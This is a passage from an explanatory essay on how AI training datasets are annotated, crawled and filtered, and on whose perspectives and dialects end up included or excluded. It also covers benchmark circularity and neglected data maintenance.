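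Dataset labels for hate speech had a correlation of 0.70 with the judgments of native English speakers and 0.46 with those of everyone else. For social acceptability, the correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.45 for people from Latin America. Judgments also differed by gender, with men on average thinking it was okay to tell a woman what to do and women thinking it was bad. Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, who resemble the datasets' original annotators.

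Part of the gap probably comes from the number of ratings. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 for each situation, and Latin America about one. Individual differences partly cancel out in an average of 28 people, so it will match the labels better than one person's answer even if the two groups hold the same views. But group size does not explain the whole gap, since people from the Baltic countries gave only 140 ratings and still reached 0.73, and people from "Confucian" countries such as China reached 0.75. These figures also make the bias look less purely Western. The team had picked items likely to divide people, so disagreement over ordinary items should be smaller.

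*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of unequal numbers by having every annotator label every item. The Google-led team recruited 123 Americans, spread across age and ethnic groups, to judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe in 350 conversations with people who had tried to provoke it. The crowd's majority answer differed from a gold label given by Google's own safety experts in 34% of conversations. The gold label was "unsafe" and the crowd's answer "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%.

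The experts also write the guidelines for Google's annotators, so their labels partly record company policy. The labels are therefore the right standard for checking whether a chatbot follows the policy, but not for finding out what the public considers safe.

Aroyo and colleagues also removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This is sensible, but an annotator who sincerely thought every reply was safe would look the same as one who wasn't paying attention. The team says it needs better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error. Its agreement scores were also inconclusive, with Latino annotators agreeing with one another most on one measure and White annotators on two others.

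Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied the kind of feedback that developers use to train chatbots. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The participants chose their own topics and got no instructions about what a good answer was. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

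Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group was 100 White Americans, the US sample as a whole tended to be slightly happier with the choice than when the group was 100 representative Americans, but non-White participants were worse off. No choice would have given most people their favourite, since even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or so on offer.

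These experiments are good evidence that the choice of annotators can change the result when a task calls for social judgement or local knowledge. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary datasets, because the researchers mostly chose material people were likely to disagree about.

### Who chooses the categories

Commercial annotators have much less freedom than PRISM's participants or Patton's domain experts. Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks observing and interviewing people at two image-annotation companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. In a summary published by the Lamarr Institute, *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* (2021), Miceli and Schuessler report that clients decided in advance which labels workers could use and how to apply them. When a picture was ambiguous, workers relied on a manager's judgement.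 Quality control checked whether the labels matched what the client wanted, and workers who ignored the instructions risked their jobs.

Miceli and Schuessler conclude that differences in power shape these datasets much more than annotators' own views do. If a client wants every face labelled "male" or "female", a more diverse team will use the same two labels. Readers would then learn little from the team's demographics, and could infer that the annotators were responsible for a decision the client had made.

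The fieldwork suggests that experiments with loose instructions overstate how much annotators' identities matter in commercial datasets. For those datasets, it is more useful to know who wrote the instructions, who paid for the work and who settled disputes than who the annotators were. However, the fieldwork covered only two companies, and detailed instructions don't remove all judgement. Annotators for DICES answered 16 specific questions about each conversation and still disagreed a great deal.

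### Keeping disagreement in the data

Some researchers now want to stop reducing annotators' answers to a single label, an approach called perspectivism. In its weak form, dataset makers publish every answer. In its strong form, developers also use the disagreement to train and test models.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, describes how testing has changed. In the Learning with Disagreements competitions, held for the third time in 2025, models predict how annotators' votes will divide. One scoring method adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 60% of annotators call a post sexist and 40% don't, a model that predicts 55% and 45% has an error of 0.1, and one that predicts 90% and 10% has an error of 0.6. A test that used only the majority label would count both as correct.

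Training a model on annotators' disagreements can also improve it. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) is about deciding how two sentences are connected, for example by cause or contrast, when no word such as "because" makes the connection explicit. Studies of this task have consistently found that models do better when trained on all the annotators' votes than on the majority label alone. But some of the variation comes from annotators who misread the text, so a dataset that keeps every vote also keeps their mistakes.

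Other models try to predict each annotator's ratings, which should help people with unusual views. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several kinds on the largest collection so far of datasets that record individual ratings on a scale. The models generally did worse on dissenters, the people they are supposed to include, than on annotators who tended to agree with others. They did not do significantly better on annotators who had supplied more ratings, so asking dissenters to label more items may not solve the problem.

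A website must still decide whether to remove a post or leave it up. In the worked example, about 34% of the votes would be "offensive" on average, and each website could set its own threshold for removal. But five annotators who were all mildly doubtful would produce the same 34%. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need to know something about who cast the votes.

### When annotators' backgrounds matter less

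Some tasks have right answers. For example, a biopsy can show whether a dark patch on a scan was a tumour, and so whether a radiologist read the scan correctly. For such tasks, dataset makers should try to be impartial in the ordinary sense. This is consistent with Haraway and Harding, who both want accurate accounts of the world.

Annotators can disagree persistently even on fairly objective tasks, though often not because of who they are. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites research on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings. If random mistakes were the only cause, more ratings should have produced a clear answer, but many sentences are ambiguous. Researchers have not linked annotators' demographics to disagreement about how sentences connect, so recruiting a more diverse team would probably change little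 for that task.

Even where backgrounds matter, demographic traits are a poor guide to what an individual will say. Santy and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement. On hate speech, the score was only 0.44 among White annotators and 0.34 among Black annotators. Groups can differ on average even when their members disagree widely. The team accepts that treating a group as uniform is "reductionist" and suggests measuring people's attitudes directly.

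A dataset maker therefore shouldn't expect one annotator to represent a whole community, as the worked example does with its fifth annotator. It makes more sense to recruit several people who have the knowledge the task requires, as Patton and colleagues did, although curators often have trouble hiring a diverse team. Demographic information is more useful after annotation, for checking whether a group's answers differ enough to matter.

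### Disclosure and positionality statements

Scheuerman and colleagues recommend that dataset makers report annotators' demographics and describe their own positions in a short statement, which is already common in social computing. They add that nobody should have to reveal something that could endanger them. This seriously limits what the disclosures can cover. A gay researcher in a country that punishes homosexuality can't safely mention being gay, even if it is highly relevant to a dataset about hate speech.

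Annotators also risk being identified, especially in small teams, where age, ethnicity and gender together may identify one person. The DICES team let people decline any demographic question. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes and forbade users of the dataset to identify participants, but acknowledge that risks remain. Publishing only totals for the whole team is safer, but other researchers then can't check how different groups voted.

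Positionality statements can also become a formality. If a journal requires one, authors can list their nationalities and ethnicities in two sentences and change nothing about the dataset. Readers may then credit the authors for honesty or dismiss the work because of who the authors are, and neither reaction helps anyone judge the labels.

Santy and colleagues' positionality statement includes both more and less useful disclosures. They report that they all live in the United States and come from Belgium and Switzerland, France, Germany, India and the United States, but readers learn little about the study from this alone. They also say that they prefer quantitative methods and assumed that positionality "can be characterized, fixed, and quantified". This is much more helpful because a critic could dispute that choice. A dataset maker could similarly disclose, for example, that everyone who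 wrote the definition of "offensive" spoke only English, and name the kinds of post they were least sure about.

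## What counts as quality text, and whose writing is filtered out

Nobody labels most of the text that language models learn from, so annotators' standpoints don't affect it, but developers still have to decide which text to keep. They usually say they want "high-quality" text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) points out that influential papers use this phrase but explain it only by giving Wikipedia as an example. In practice, text counts as high-quality if a crawler finds it and a series of filters lets it through.

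### Which pages a crawler finds

According to a Mozilla Foundation count cited on Common Crawl's blog, 64% of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's web archive. In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) studied how Common Crawl chooses pages, mainly by interviewing its director and main engineer in mid-2023.

Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked websites by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to all the others, counted in links. Each site that links to it directly adds 1 to its score, each site two links away adds 1/2, each site three links away adds 1/3, and so on. Suppose ten sites link directly to a national newspaper and 200 more are two links away. The newspaper scores 10 + 100 = 110. A village newsletter with one direct link and ten sites two links away scores 1 + 5 = 6. The newspaper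 is more likely to be in the next crawl, and the crawler will copy more of its pages.

Common Crawl needs a rule like this because it knew of 25 billion addresses in August 2023 and stops at about three billion pages per crawl. The engineer told Baack that this one avoids spam better than similar measures. But links come from people who have websites, and Baack argues that the method makes writing from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. The crawler gives some priority to new pages and to those it has not visited for a while, but about half the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared before, partly because the same sites keep scoring highly.

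Most of the archive is in English, partly because Common Crawl's computers are in the United States and multilingual sites tend to send them the English version. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated that just over half the pages in C4, Google's English dataset, were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites rent servers abroad, so the real gap is probably smaller.

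Common Crawl removes very little apart from spam. Its director told Baack that someone studying hate speech, for example, would need the hateful pages. That is a good policy for an archive, but it means that people who make datasets from Common Crawl have to decide what content to filter out.

### How the filters work

The simplest filters are rules about form. C4's makers dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and pages with fewer than five sentences. Such rules remove menus and error messages, but also many poems and chat messages. Block lists work similarly, deleting any page that contains a listed word, whatever the word means there.

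A language identifier compares the words and letter sequences in a text with samples of known languages, then gives a probability for each language. C4 includes only pages that the program rated at least 99% likely to be English. A page in a dialect with unusual spellings might score 90%, so C4's filter would remove it, though a less strict filter would keep it.

Perplexity filters measure how predictable a text is. Developers train a small language model on reference text, often Wikipedia, and have it predict each word of a web page from the words before it. If the model gives the correct words an average probability (geometric mean) of 1 in 50, the page has a perplexity of 50. Less predictable pages score higher, and developers keep the pages with low scores. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) traces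 this method to CCNet, a pipeline from 2019. A low score means that a page reads like the reference text, whether or not the page is true, so correct advice about bicycle repair written in slang could easily score worse than a made-up encyclopaedia entry.

Other filters learn from two sets of text. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference text, including Wikipedia and books, from ordinary Common Crawl pages. The classifier gives each word or short phrase a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights on a page, and converts the total into a probability that the page belongs with the reference text. Developers can choose how high that probability must be for a page to be kept. According to Baack, the makers of Pile-CC, another filtered version of Common Crawl, chose a threshold that gave them a dataset of the size they needed.

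The newest kind of filter scores pages for educational value. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model graded about 450,000 English pages from 0 to 5, and a small classifier then learned to predict those grades. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had people grade 511 of these pages on the same scale. They took up to 100 pages for each grade but found only 11 with the top grade. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in computer science, English, physics and mathematics took part, and three graded each page.

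In a pilot, some annotators misunderstood the written guidelines, so the team trained them first. After that, at least two of the three annotators for each page agreed on 78.5% of pages. On a few pages the grades were more than three points apart, and the team concluded that the educational value of those pages was a matter of opinion. Ali and colleagues translated the 511 pages into 35 European languages and used them to choose which language models should grade web pages in all 35, so fifteen people's opinions of English pages became the standard for judging pages in other languages, such as Basque.

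### What C4's block list removed

To remove pornography from C4, its makers used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", a public list originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. One of them told Orr and Crawford that the team left the list unchanged because editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad" into the dataset. The same interviews suggest that Google also did not want to call some web content better than other content.

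Taking the list as it was is an example of the impartiality that Scheuerman and colleagues describe. It failed because the team adopted the beliefs of the people who wrote the list, which was made for another purpose.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but about 21% of the text, probably because a single listed word is enough to remove a document and longer documents are more likely to contain one.

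Dodge and colleagues then sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than documents that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team read some of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be inoffensive or non-sexual. By this count, most of these removals were correct, but the list also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

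The list affected dialects unevenly. It removed 42% of the documents that a dialect detector classed as African American Language and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. Part of the difference is probably because the list includes words whose offensiveness depends on the speaker, such as a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. In the finished dataset, the detector classed 97.8% of documents as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American Language.

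The filters also let in a lot of text that few people would call natural English. The largest source in C4 was Google's patent website. More than a tenth of its patents came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of them were probably machine translations. Even a badly translated patent can pass the filters, because they check for things like complete sentences and swear words.

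One of C4's creators later called its block list "very poor and boneheaded" as a way to remove pornography. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using block lists to filter web text.

### African American Language in web datasets

The figures for dialects depend on the detector. Another team trained it on 60 million tweets, using census data about the places the tweets came from, and web pages are not much like tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same detector on 12 mostly English datasets, but also asked native speakers to check some of the results.

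African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, which many but not all African Americans use. For example, "he be driving" means he drives regularly. The detector found very little of it in any of the datasets. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Documents classed as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| C4 without the block list | 0.11% |
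| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 has the highest share and has had relatively little filtering. FineWeb-Edu has the lowest, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, and consists of the FineWeb pages that scored well for educational value. Deas and colleagues call the variety underrepresented compared with the US population. That is a demanding standard, since the web is international and many people who speak the variety at home write differently online. But these factors can't explain the difference between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because both draw on the same web.

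To check the detector, three native speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics judged 1,054 texts from C4 and the version without the block list. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts to which the detector had assigned a 50% to 60% probability of being in that variety, but in only 23.0% of those with a probability above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or of musicians such as Lil Wayne. The detector had apparently learned that these names appear in Black users' tweets.

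The real shares may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, unless the detector also misses many genuine examples. Its mistakes also cast doubt on the 42% removal rate in Dodge and colleagues' study, because a page of rap titles may well contain a word on the block list. A second program, which detects 17 grammatical features such as the missing "is" in "he at home", gives better evidence. Deas and colleagues found that the block list made all of these features rarer. The exact rate is uncertain, but the list probably removed a disproportionate amount of text in this variety.

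The native speakers also thought that 51% of the C4 texts containing features of the variety were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person at all, and others were forum posts or companies' social media posts that imitated the variety. About 12% of the documents the detector picked out of C4 shared phrases with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this material would learn a distorted version of how the variety's speakers talk.

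The judges considered 28.9% of the C4 texts inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% stereotypical. These figures are much less reliable because the judges often disagreed, even though all three came from the same speech community and had similar training. They hardly agreed about what was appropriate (a kappa of 0.188), and on stereotypes they agreed no more than chance would predict. The version without the block list contained more of both kinds of text, so the list partly worked as its users intended.

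Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts that the detector classed as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. The latter is their term for the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave lower scores to African American Language.

This result is hard to interpret because the team used only texts the detector was at least 80% sure about. In C4, those texts were the least likely to be genuine, so some filters may have been rejecting texts such as lists of rappers. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, which weakens the case for blaming Wikipedia-based filters in particular. When the team tested texts from known sources, most filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than tweets or lyrics. But the web has few such transcripts, and Deas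 and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

Adding more African American Language to training data would not necessarily please the people who speak it. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that write mainstream English, so a model needs to understand the language but may not need to imitate it. They also warn that collecting more of a community's writing without its consent could harm its privacy.

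### A test with school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues avoided the detector problem by using text whose origin they knew. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and matched each school to data about its area. They then rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. Their reference text was Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

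The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. The researchers expected this, because schools with more money can probably produce more professional-looking newspapers. But the filter's scores did not match other measures of quality, such as how factual a news source is or whether a book has won literary prizes. This is evidence against the possible defense that the filter favored these newspapers because it was measuring real quality.

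Subject and style also had large effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by about 9. Each estimate controls for the other features. A student's first-person article about the school canteen would score low even if it were excellent.

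These preferences reflect the reference text, so the filter could score canteen reviews badly even if nobody at OpenAI disliked them. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are US presidents, and Queen Victoria is the only woman among the ten.

The newspapers are not a random sample, since all the schools used the same website template. Teachers also probably edited some of the articles. The study does not examine how a model trained on the filtered text would behave, but it is good evidence that a filter can favour some social groups without any information about who wrote a text.

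### How small differences add up

Most datasets go through several filters, so moderate differences at each one can compound into a large loss. Suppose 10,000 of a million web pages are in some variety of English. The first filter keeps 15% of those pages and 30% of the others. The second keeps 25% of the remaining pages in that variety and 50% of the remaining others. This leaves 375 pages in the variety, and its share of the dataset falls from 1% to about 0.25%.

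| | Other pages | Pages in the variety | Variety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| After the first filter | 297,000 | 1,500 | 0.50% |
| After the second filter | 148,500 | 375 | 0.25% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Each filter keeps this variety at half the rate of other text, so its share halves each time, and a third filter of the same kind would reduce it to about 0.13%. The differences don't always multiply like this, and the only way to know is to count what each filter removes. If both filters penalize the same feature, such as unusual spelling, the pages that pass the first may pass the second at a fairly high rate.

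### Languages with little text online

For many languages, text is already scarce before any quality filter runs. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public collections of web text, with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. English makes up 55% of it. In up to 25 of the language datasets, more than half the documents come from biblical websites, and this is especially common for African languages.

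For some languages, the longest text online may be a Bible translation. Such translations are usually careful work, but a model that learns a language mostly from the Bible gets a lot of text about kings and prophets and very little about phones, football or hospital appointments. It also learns from translated text rather than from what speakers of the language chose to write themselves.

Language identifiers also make more mistakes with languages that resemble bigger ones. Fluent speakers checked samples in 23 languages and found that most of the Bosnian dataset was Serbian, with an estimated 66% to 75% of documents in the wrong language. In the Asturian dataset, 19% to 31% of documents were in another language, often Spanish. The estimates for English and German were at most 1%. Bosnian and Serbian speakers can understand each other, so the practical harm may be small, but a dataset's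 size can overstate how well it covers a language.

The checkers also marked text that seemed unnatural, such as word lists aimed at search engines. One Czech annotator marked 34% of documents this way and another marked 1%. Because annotators can differ this much, a filter that removes "unnatural" text must depend on someone's opinion of what sounds natural.

Strict filtering is especially a problem for small datasets. When Turki and colleagues kept only the best-scoring 10% of their Arabic text, they had to repeat it ten times to have enough to train a fairly small model. Most other languages have far less text than Arabic.

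### Benchmark scores and circularity

Developers filter text because models trained on filtered text do better on tests and often cost less to train. According to Turki and colleagues, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu's filtered text matched one trained on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered English, using a tenth as much text. That saving may determine whether a small laboratory can afford to train a model at all.

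Critics reply that this is circular. If developers define quality as text that resembles textbooks and encyclopaedias, and then test models with exam questions, the filter will seem to work whatever else it removes. Deas and colleagues add that the usual tests probably contain very little African American Language, so a model can lose it without scoring lower. Similarly, one of C4's makers told Orr and Crawford that most benchmarks don't mention sex, so removing the subject with the block list "probably doesn't hurt the model".

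Turki and colleagues' own filter clearly shows the overlap. They trained it to recognise good text partly on questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and INCLUDE, a set of regional exam questions in many languages. They then judged the resulting models partly on tests from the same two families. The models may not have seen the answers, but the filter favoured text that resembled the tests.

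For *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in 21 languages. One model learned from text that had gone through only simple rules and deduplication, and another from the 10% of pages that scored highest for educational value.

| Test | Simple rules only | Educational filter | Gain in points |
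|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | 38.8% | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 31.8% | 37.4% | 5.6 |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions) | 27.4% | 29.9% | 2.5 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 28.2% | 29.1% | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (endings to everyday scenes) | 54.3% | 54.7% | 0.4 |
| Average of nine tests | 38.5% | 41.4% | 2.9 |

The filter helped most on school science and hardly at all on everyday scenes. This is consistent with the charge of circularity, but also with the innocent explanation that models, like people, learn science from educational text. The results are a good reason to use this filter for a model meant for schoolchildren, but a much weaker reason to call the selected text better in general.

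The results also do not support the fear that such filters destroy regional knowledge. The score on INCLUDE went up slightly with the filter, though both models were close to the 25% that guessing would give. Models with eight billion parameters scored well above guessing, at 38.0% without the filter and 38.2% with it. However, Sabolčec and colleagues applied the filter to the larger model only in the last stage of its training, after it had already had plenty of opportunity to learn regional facts from 9.5 trillion tokens.

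Some of the gains are also hard to explain as circular. In Turki and colleagues' Chinese experiments, filtering raised the score on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, from 35.5% to 41.9%. XNLI has little in common with an exam in history or law. So filters do seem to improve some general skills, but a benchmark average overstates the improvement when the benchmarks and the filter share a source, and it leaves out whatever the benchmarks don't test.

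### Filters adapted from English

Many languages lack enough examples of "good" text to train a filter, so developers increasingly adapt English ones. Sabolčec and colleagues did this for over 100 languages in four steps:

1. They took a random 0.1% of the web pages in the 100 languages with the most text and had a language model translate them into English, about five million pages in all.
2. Existing English filters scored the translations.
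3. A small network learned to predict each score from the page in its original language.
4. The network scored the full datasets, and the team kept the top 10% of pages in each language.

Taking the top 10% of each language is a sensible precaution. The network tends to give lower scores to languages it was not trained on, so a single cut-off would have removed more text in those languages.

The method works well by the usual measures. Models trained on the selected text did about as well as models trained with filters built from multilingual examples. Turki and colleagues trained a filter only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to choose French text. Surprisingly, the resulting model scored higher on average than one that used a filter trained on French.

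If a Nordic filter can select good French text, quality may be partly independent of language. Turki and colleagues suggest that quality consists of things like dense information and coherent logic, and is not just a matter of taste. But they admit that the filter may instead have learned formatting that good examples share in every language, such as the layout of a Wikipedia article or a question and answer. If so, it would reject good writing with a different layout, such as a transcribed oral history.

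Sabolčec and colleagues used questions about customs in different countries to test whether an English standard damages cultural knowledge. Their adapted filter led to an average score of 61.6%, compared with 61.4% for the strongest multilingual filter and 59.3% for a version trained only on English pages. They conclude that adapting a filter does not introduce a cultural bias, as long as the original English filter has none.

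That condition is hard to take for granted, given what Gururangan and colleagues found about an earlier English filter. The cultural test also compared only two filters, with no model that finished its training on unfiltered text, so it shows that the adapted filter is no worse than its rival, but not that either is harmless. Translation may also hide some of the problem, because a page in colloquial Egyptian Arabic can become fairly standard English before it reaches the English filter. The team asked the translating model to keep the original's style and even its mistakes, which should help, but dialects rarely have an equivalent in another language.

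### From training text to the views models express

Filters change which people and publications a model learns from, so they could also change the opinions it expresses. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) reports that researchers traced gender and racial biases in older, smaller language models to their training data. The paper adds that newer models are harder to study this way because their datasets are so large and companies reveal so little about them.

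Dodge and colleagues tried to trace one bias to C4. They put 294,000 questions to a model built on C4, comparing people of 15 ethnicities on matters such as which of two women was a bad driver. None of the questions included the information needed to answer it. The model tended to choose "Jewish" for favourable answers and "Arab" for unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

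The gap was 7.5 percentage points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 in its New York Times articles, and zero in its articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. A filter that favours one of these publications over the other would therefore change the associations in the data. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the text caused the model's answers, which would have required training models on different selections of text and comparing them.

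In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues did something close to this by further training existing language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire mostly moved in the direction of the text. This is better evidence that training text can affect opinions, but the researchers deliberately chose partisan text. A quality filter changes the mix of training text less directly, and its effect on opinions could be much smaller.

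Later training can change a model's output without removing what it learned earlier. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American Language and in mainstream English and asked what kind of job the writer had. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to writers who used African American Language. Models trained on human feedback produced more favourable statements about African Americans when the question mentioned race openly, but they still associated the dialect with less prestigious jobs. The models are now several generations old, and the study did not test whether different pretraining text would have prevented the problem. Still, the results give developers a reason to test a model's responses to people who write in a dialect, as well as its statements about them.

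## Model work and data work

The last of the four pairs in the 2021 study contrasts model work with data work. Model work is designing and improving algorithms, while data work is collecting, labelling, documenting and maintaining the data they learn from.

People pursue efficiency, universality and impartiality as aims when they make a dataset. The preference for model work is about careers, and it shows in what conferences publish, what employers look for and what universities teach. This preference may therefore help explain the other three. A researcher who spends six months asking people for consent, or finding out where pictures came from, has six months less to work on the algorithm that will get the paper accepted. If this explanation is right, dataset makers should take more care once their profession rewards it.

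### What the 2021 study counted

Scheuerman and colleagues found that 97 of the 114 publications presented an algorithm, and only 15 were entirely about the dataset. On average, 41% of a paper's paragraphs described the data, but most papers either covered little else or hardly mentioned the data.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The dataset was the main contribution of 59 papers and a method or algorithm was the main contribution of 53, a nearly even split. An algorithm can also be useful in a dataset paper, because a first attempt at the task shows readers how hard the task is. Scheuerman and colleagues say that leading conferences rarely publish papers about data alone, but their sample can't confirm this because it excludes rejected papers.

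The study has more direct evidence of how researchers look after data. Of the 114 publications, 69 gave a web address for the dataset, and 46 still worked when the team checked. Only three datasets had a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference that can still work after a dataset's web address changes. Most were on a personal or laboratory website, which may disappear when its owner changes jobs.

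Losing a third of the addresses is fairly normal for the web. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later. But many of these researchers had said they were sharing data so that others could repeat and compare results. When a dataset disappears, critics can no longer inspect it, even though people who downloaded it early can keep using it.

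### Data cascades

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when developers neglect data in systems that people rely on. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 practitioners: 23 in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 across Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and Ghana. All of them worked in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer diagnosis and road safety.

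The team uses "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a problem with the data causes further problems later, often after the system is in use. Among the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

One cascade began when a team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The developers apparently assumed that their poaching records were reasonably complete. After they deployed the model, the patrollers who were supposed to follow its predictions told them the locations were wrong. The developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data only after they worked with the patrollers. The mistake could have led to animals' deaths, because there were too few patrollers to cover every area, and sending them to the wrong ones would have left others unguarded.

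A test on held-back records would probably have missed the problem, because attacks that nobody recorded would be missing from those too. The patrollers knew enough to spot the mistake, so a few conversations with them at the start might have prevented it.

Sambasivan and colleagues sort the cascades by cause.

| Cause | Practitioners affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable physical conditions | 54.7% | Bad weather shifts a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
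| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | The poaching records leave out most attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Field staff forget to reset a GPS app, which records every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators change a data format, and a team loses four months of medical robotics data |

Many practitioners said that data work was slow and hard to get credit for, while model work led to publications and jobs. Their training had also prepared them badly, because university courses used clean, ready-made datasets, but 74% of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch.

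The people who gathered data for them often had even less reason to be careful. One start-up founder recalled a community health worker in India who earned 3,000 rupees a month and had once collected good data, but lost the motivation because it made no difference to the pay.

The interviews are good evidence that data problems are common in this kind of work, but weaker evidence that low prestige causes them. The researchers found participants partly through professional networks and relied on the participants' own accounts. Some of the problems, such as dust getting into pictures of patients' eyes at a rural clinic, would occur even if data work were prestigious.

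Still, some precautions take so little effort that it is hard to explain why teams skip them. An American team collecting data in a Nordic ocean took notes so detailed that they included when people stopped for lunch. The lunch record later helped the team diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

### Who looks after a dataset once it is public

Even a well-made dataset needs maintenance. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that WordNet, which dates from the 1980s, includes "chimneysweep" but not "smartphone". Copies of a dataset can also come to differ. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that several versions of Iris, a widely used set of flower measurements, circulated for years with different numbers.

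Datasets that consist of links need constant attention because the linked pages disappear. One dataset maker quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) described writing programs that regularly check whether each item is still available. The paper recommends keeping some of the collected data in reserve to replace lost items without changing the dataset's balance. This is sensible, but someone has to keep doing it after the grant ends and the students who built the dataset have graduated.

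Withdrawing a dataset is also work, and makers often do it badly. Luccioni and colleagues examined six cases in which makers removed all or part of a dataset after criticism. The makers of Tiny Images, which had more than 1,700 citations according to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), did it best. They published a letter that explained the problem and asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies.

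Microsoft gave much less guidance when it removed MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of web photographs of supposed celebrities that included private individuals. It gave no reason on the website and told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over". In less than two months, someone had put a copy on a file-sharing site. DukeMTMC's web page also disappeared without explanation, though one of the dataset's makers apologised in the university's student newspaper. A researcher elsewhere could easily have missed both withdrawals.

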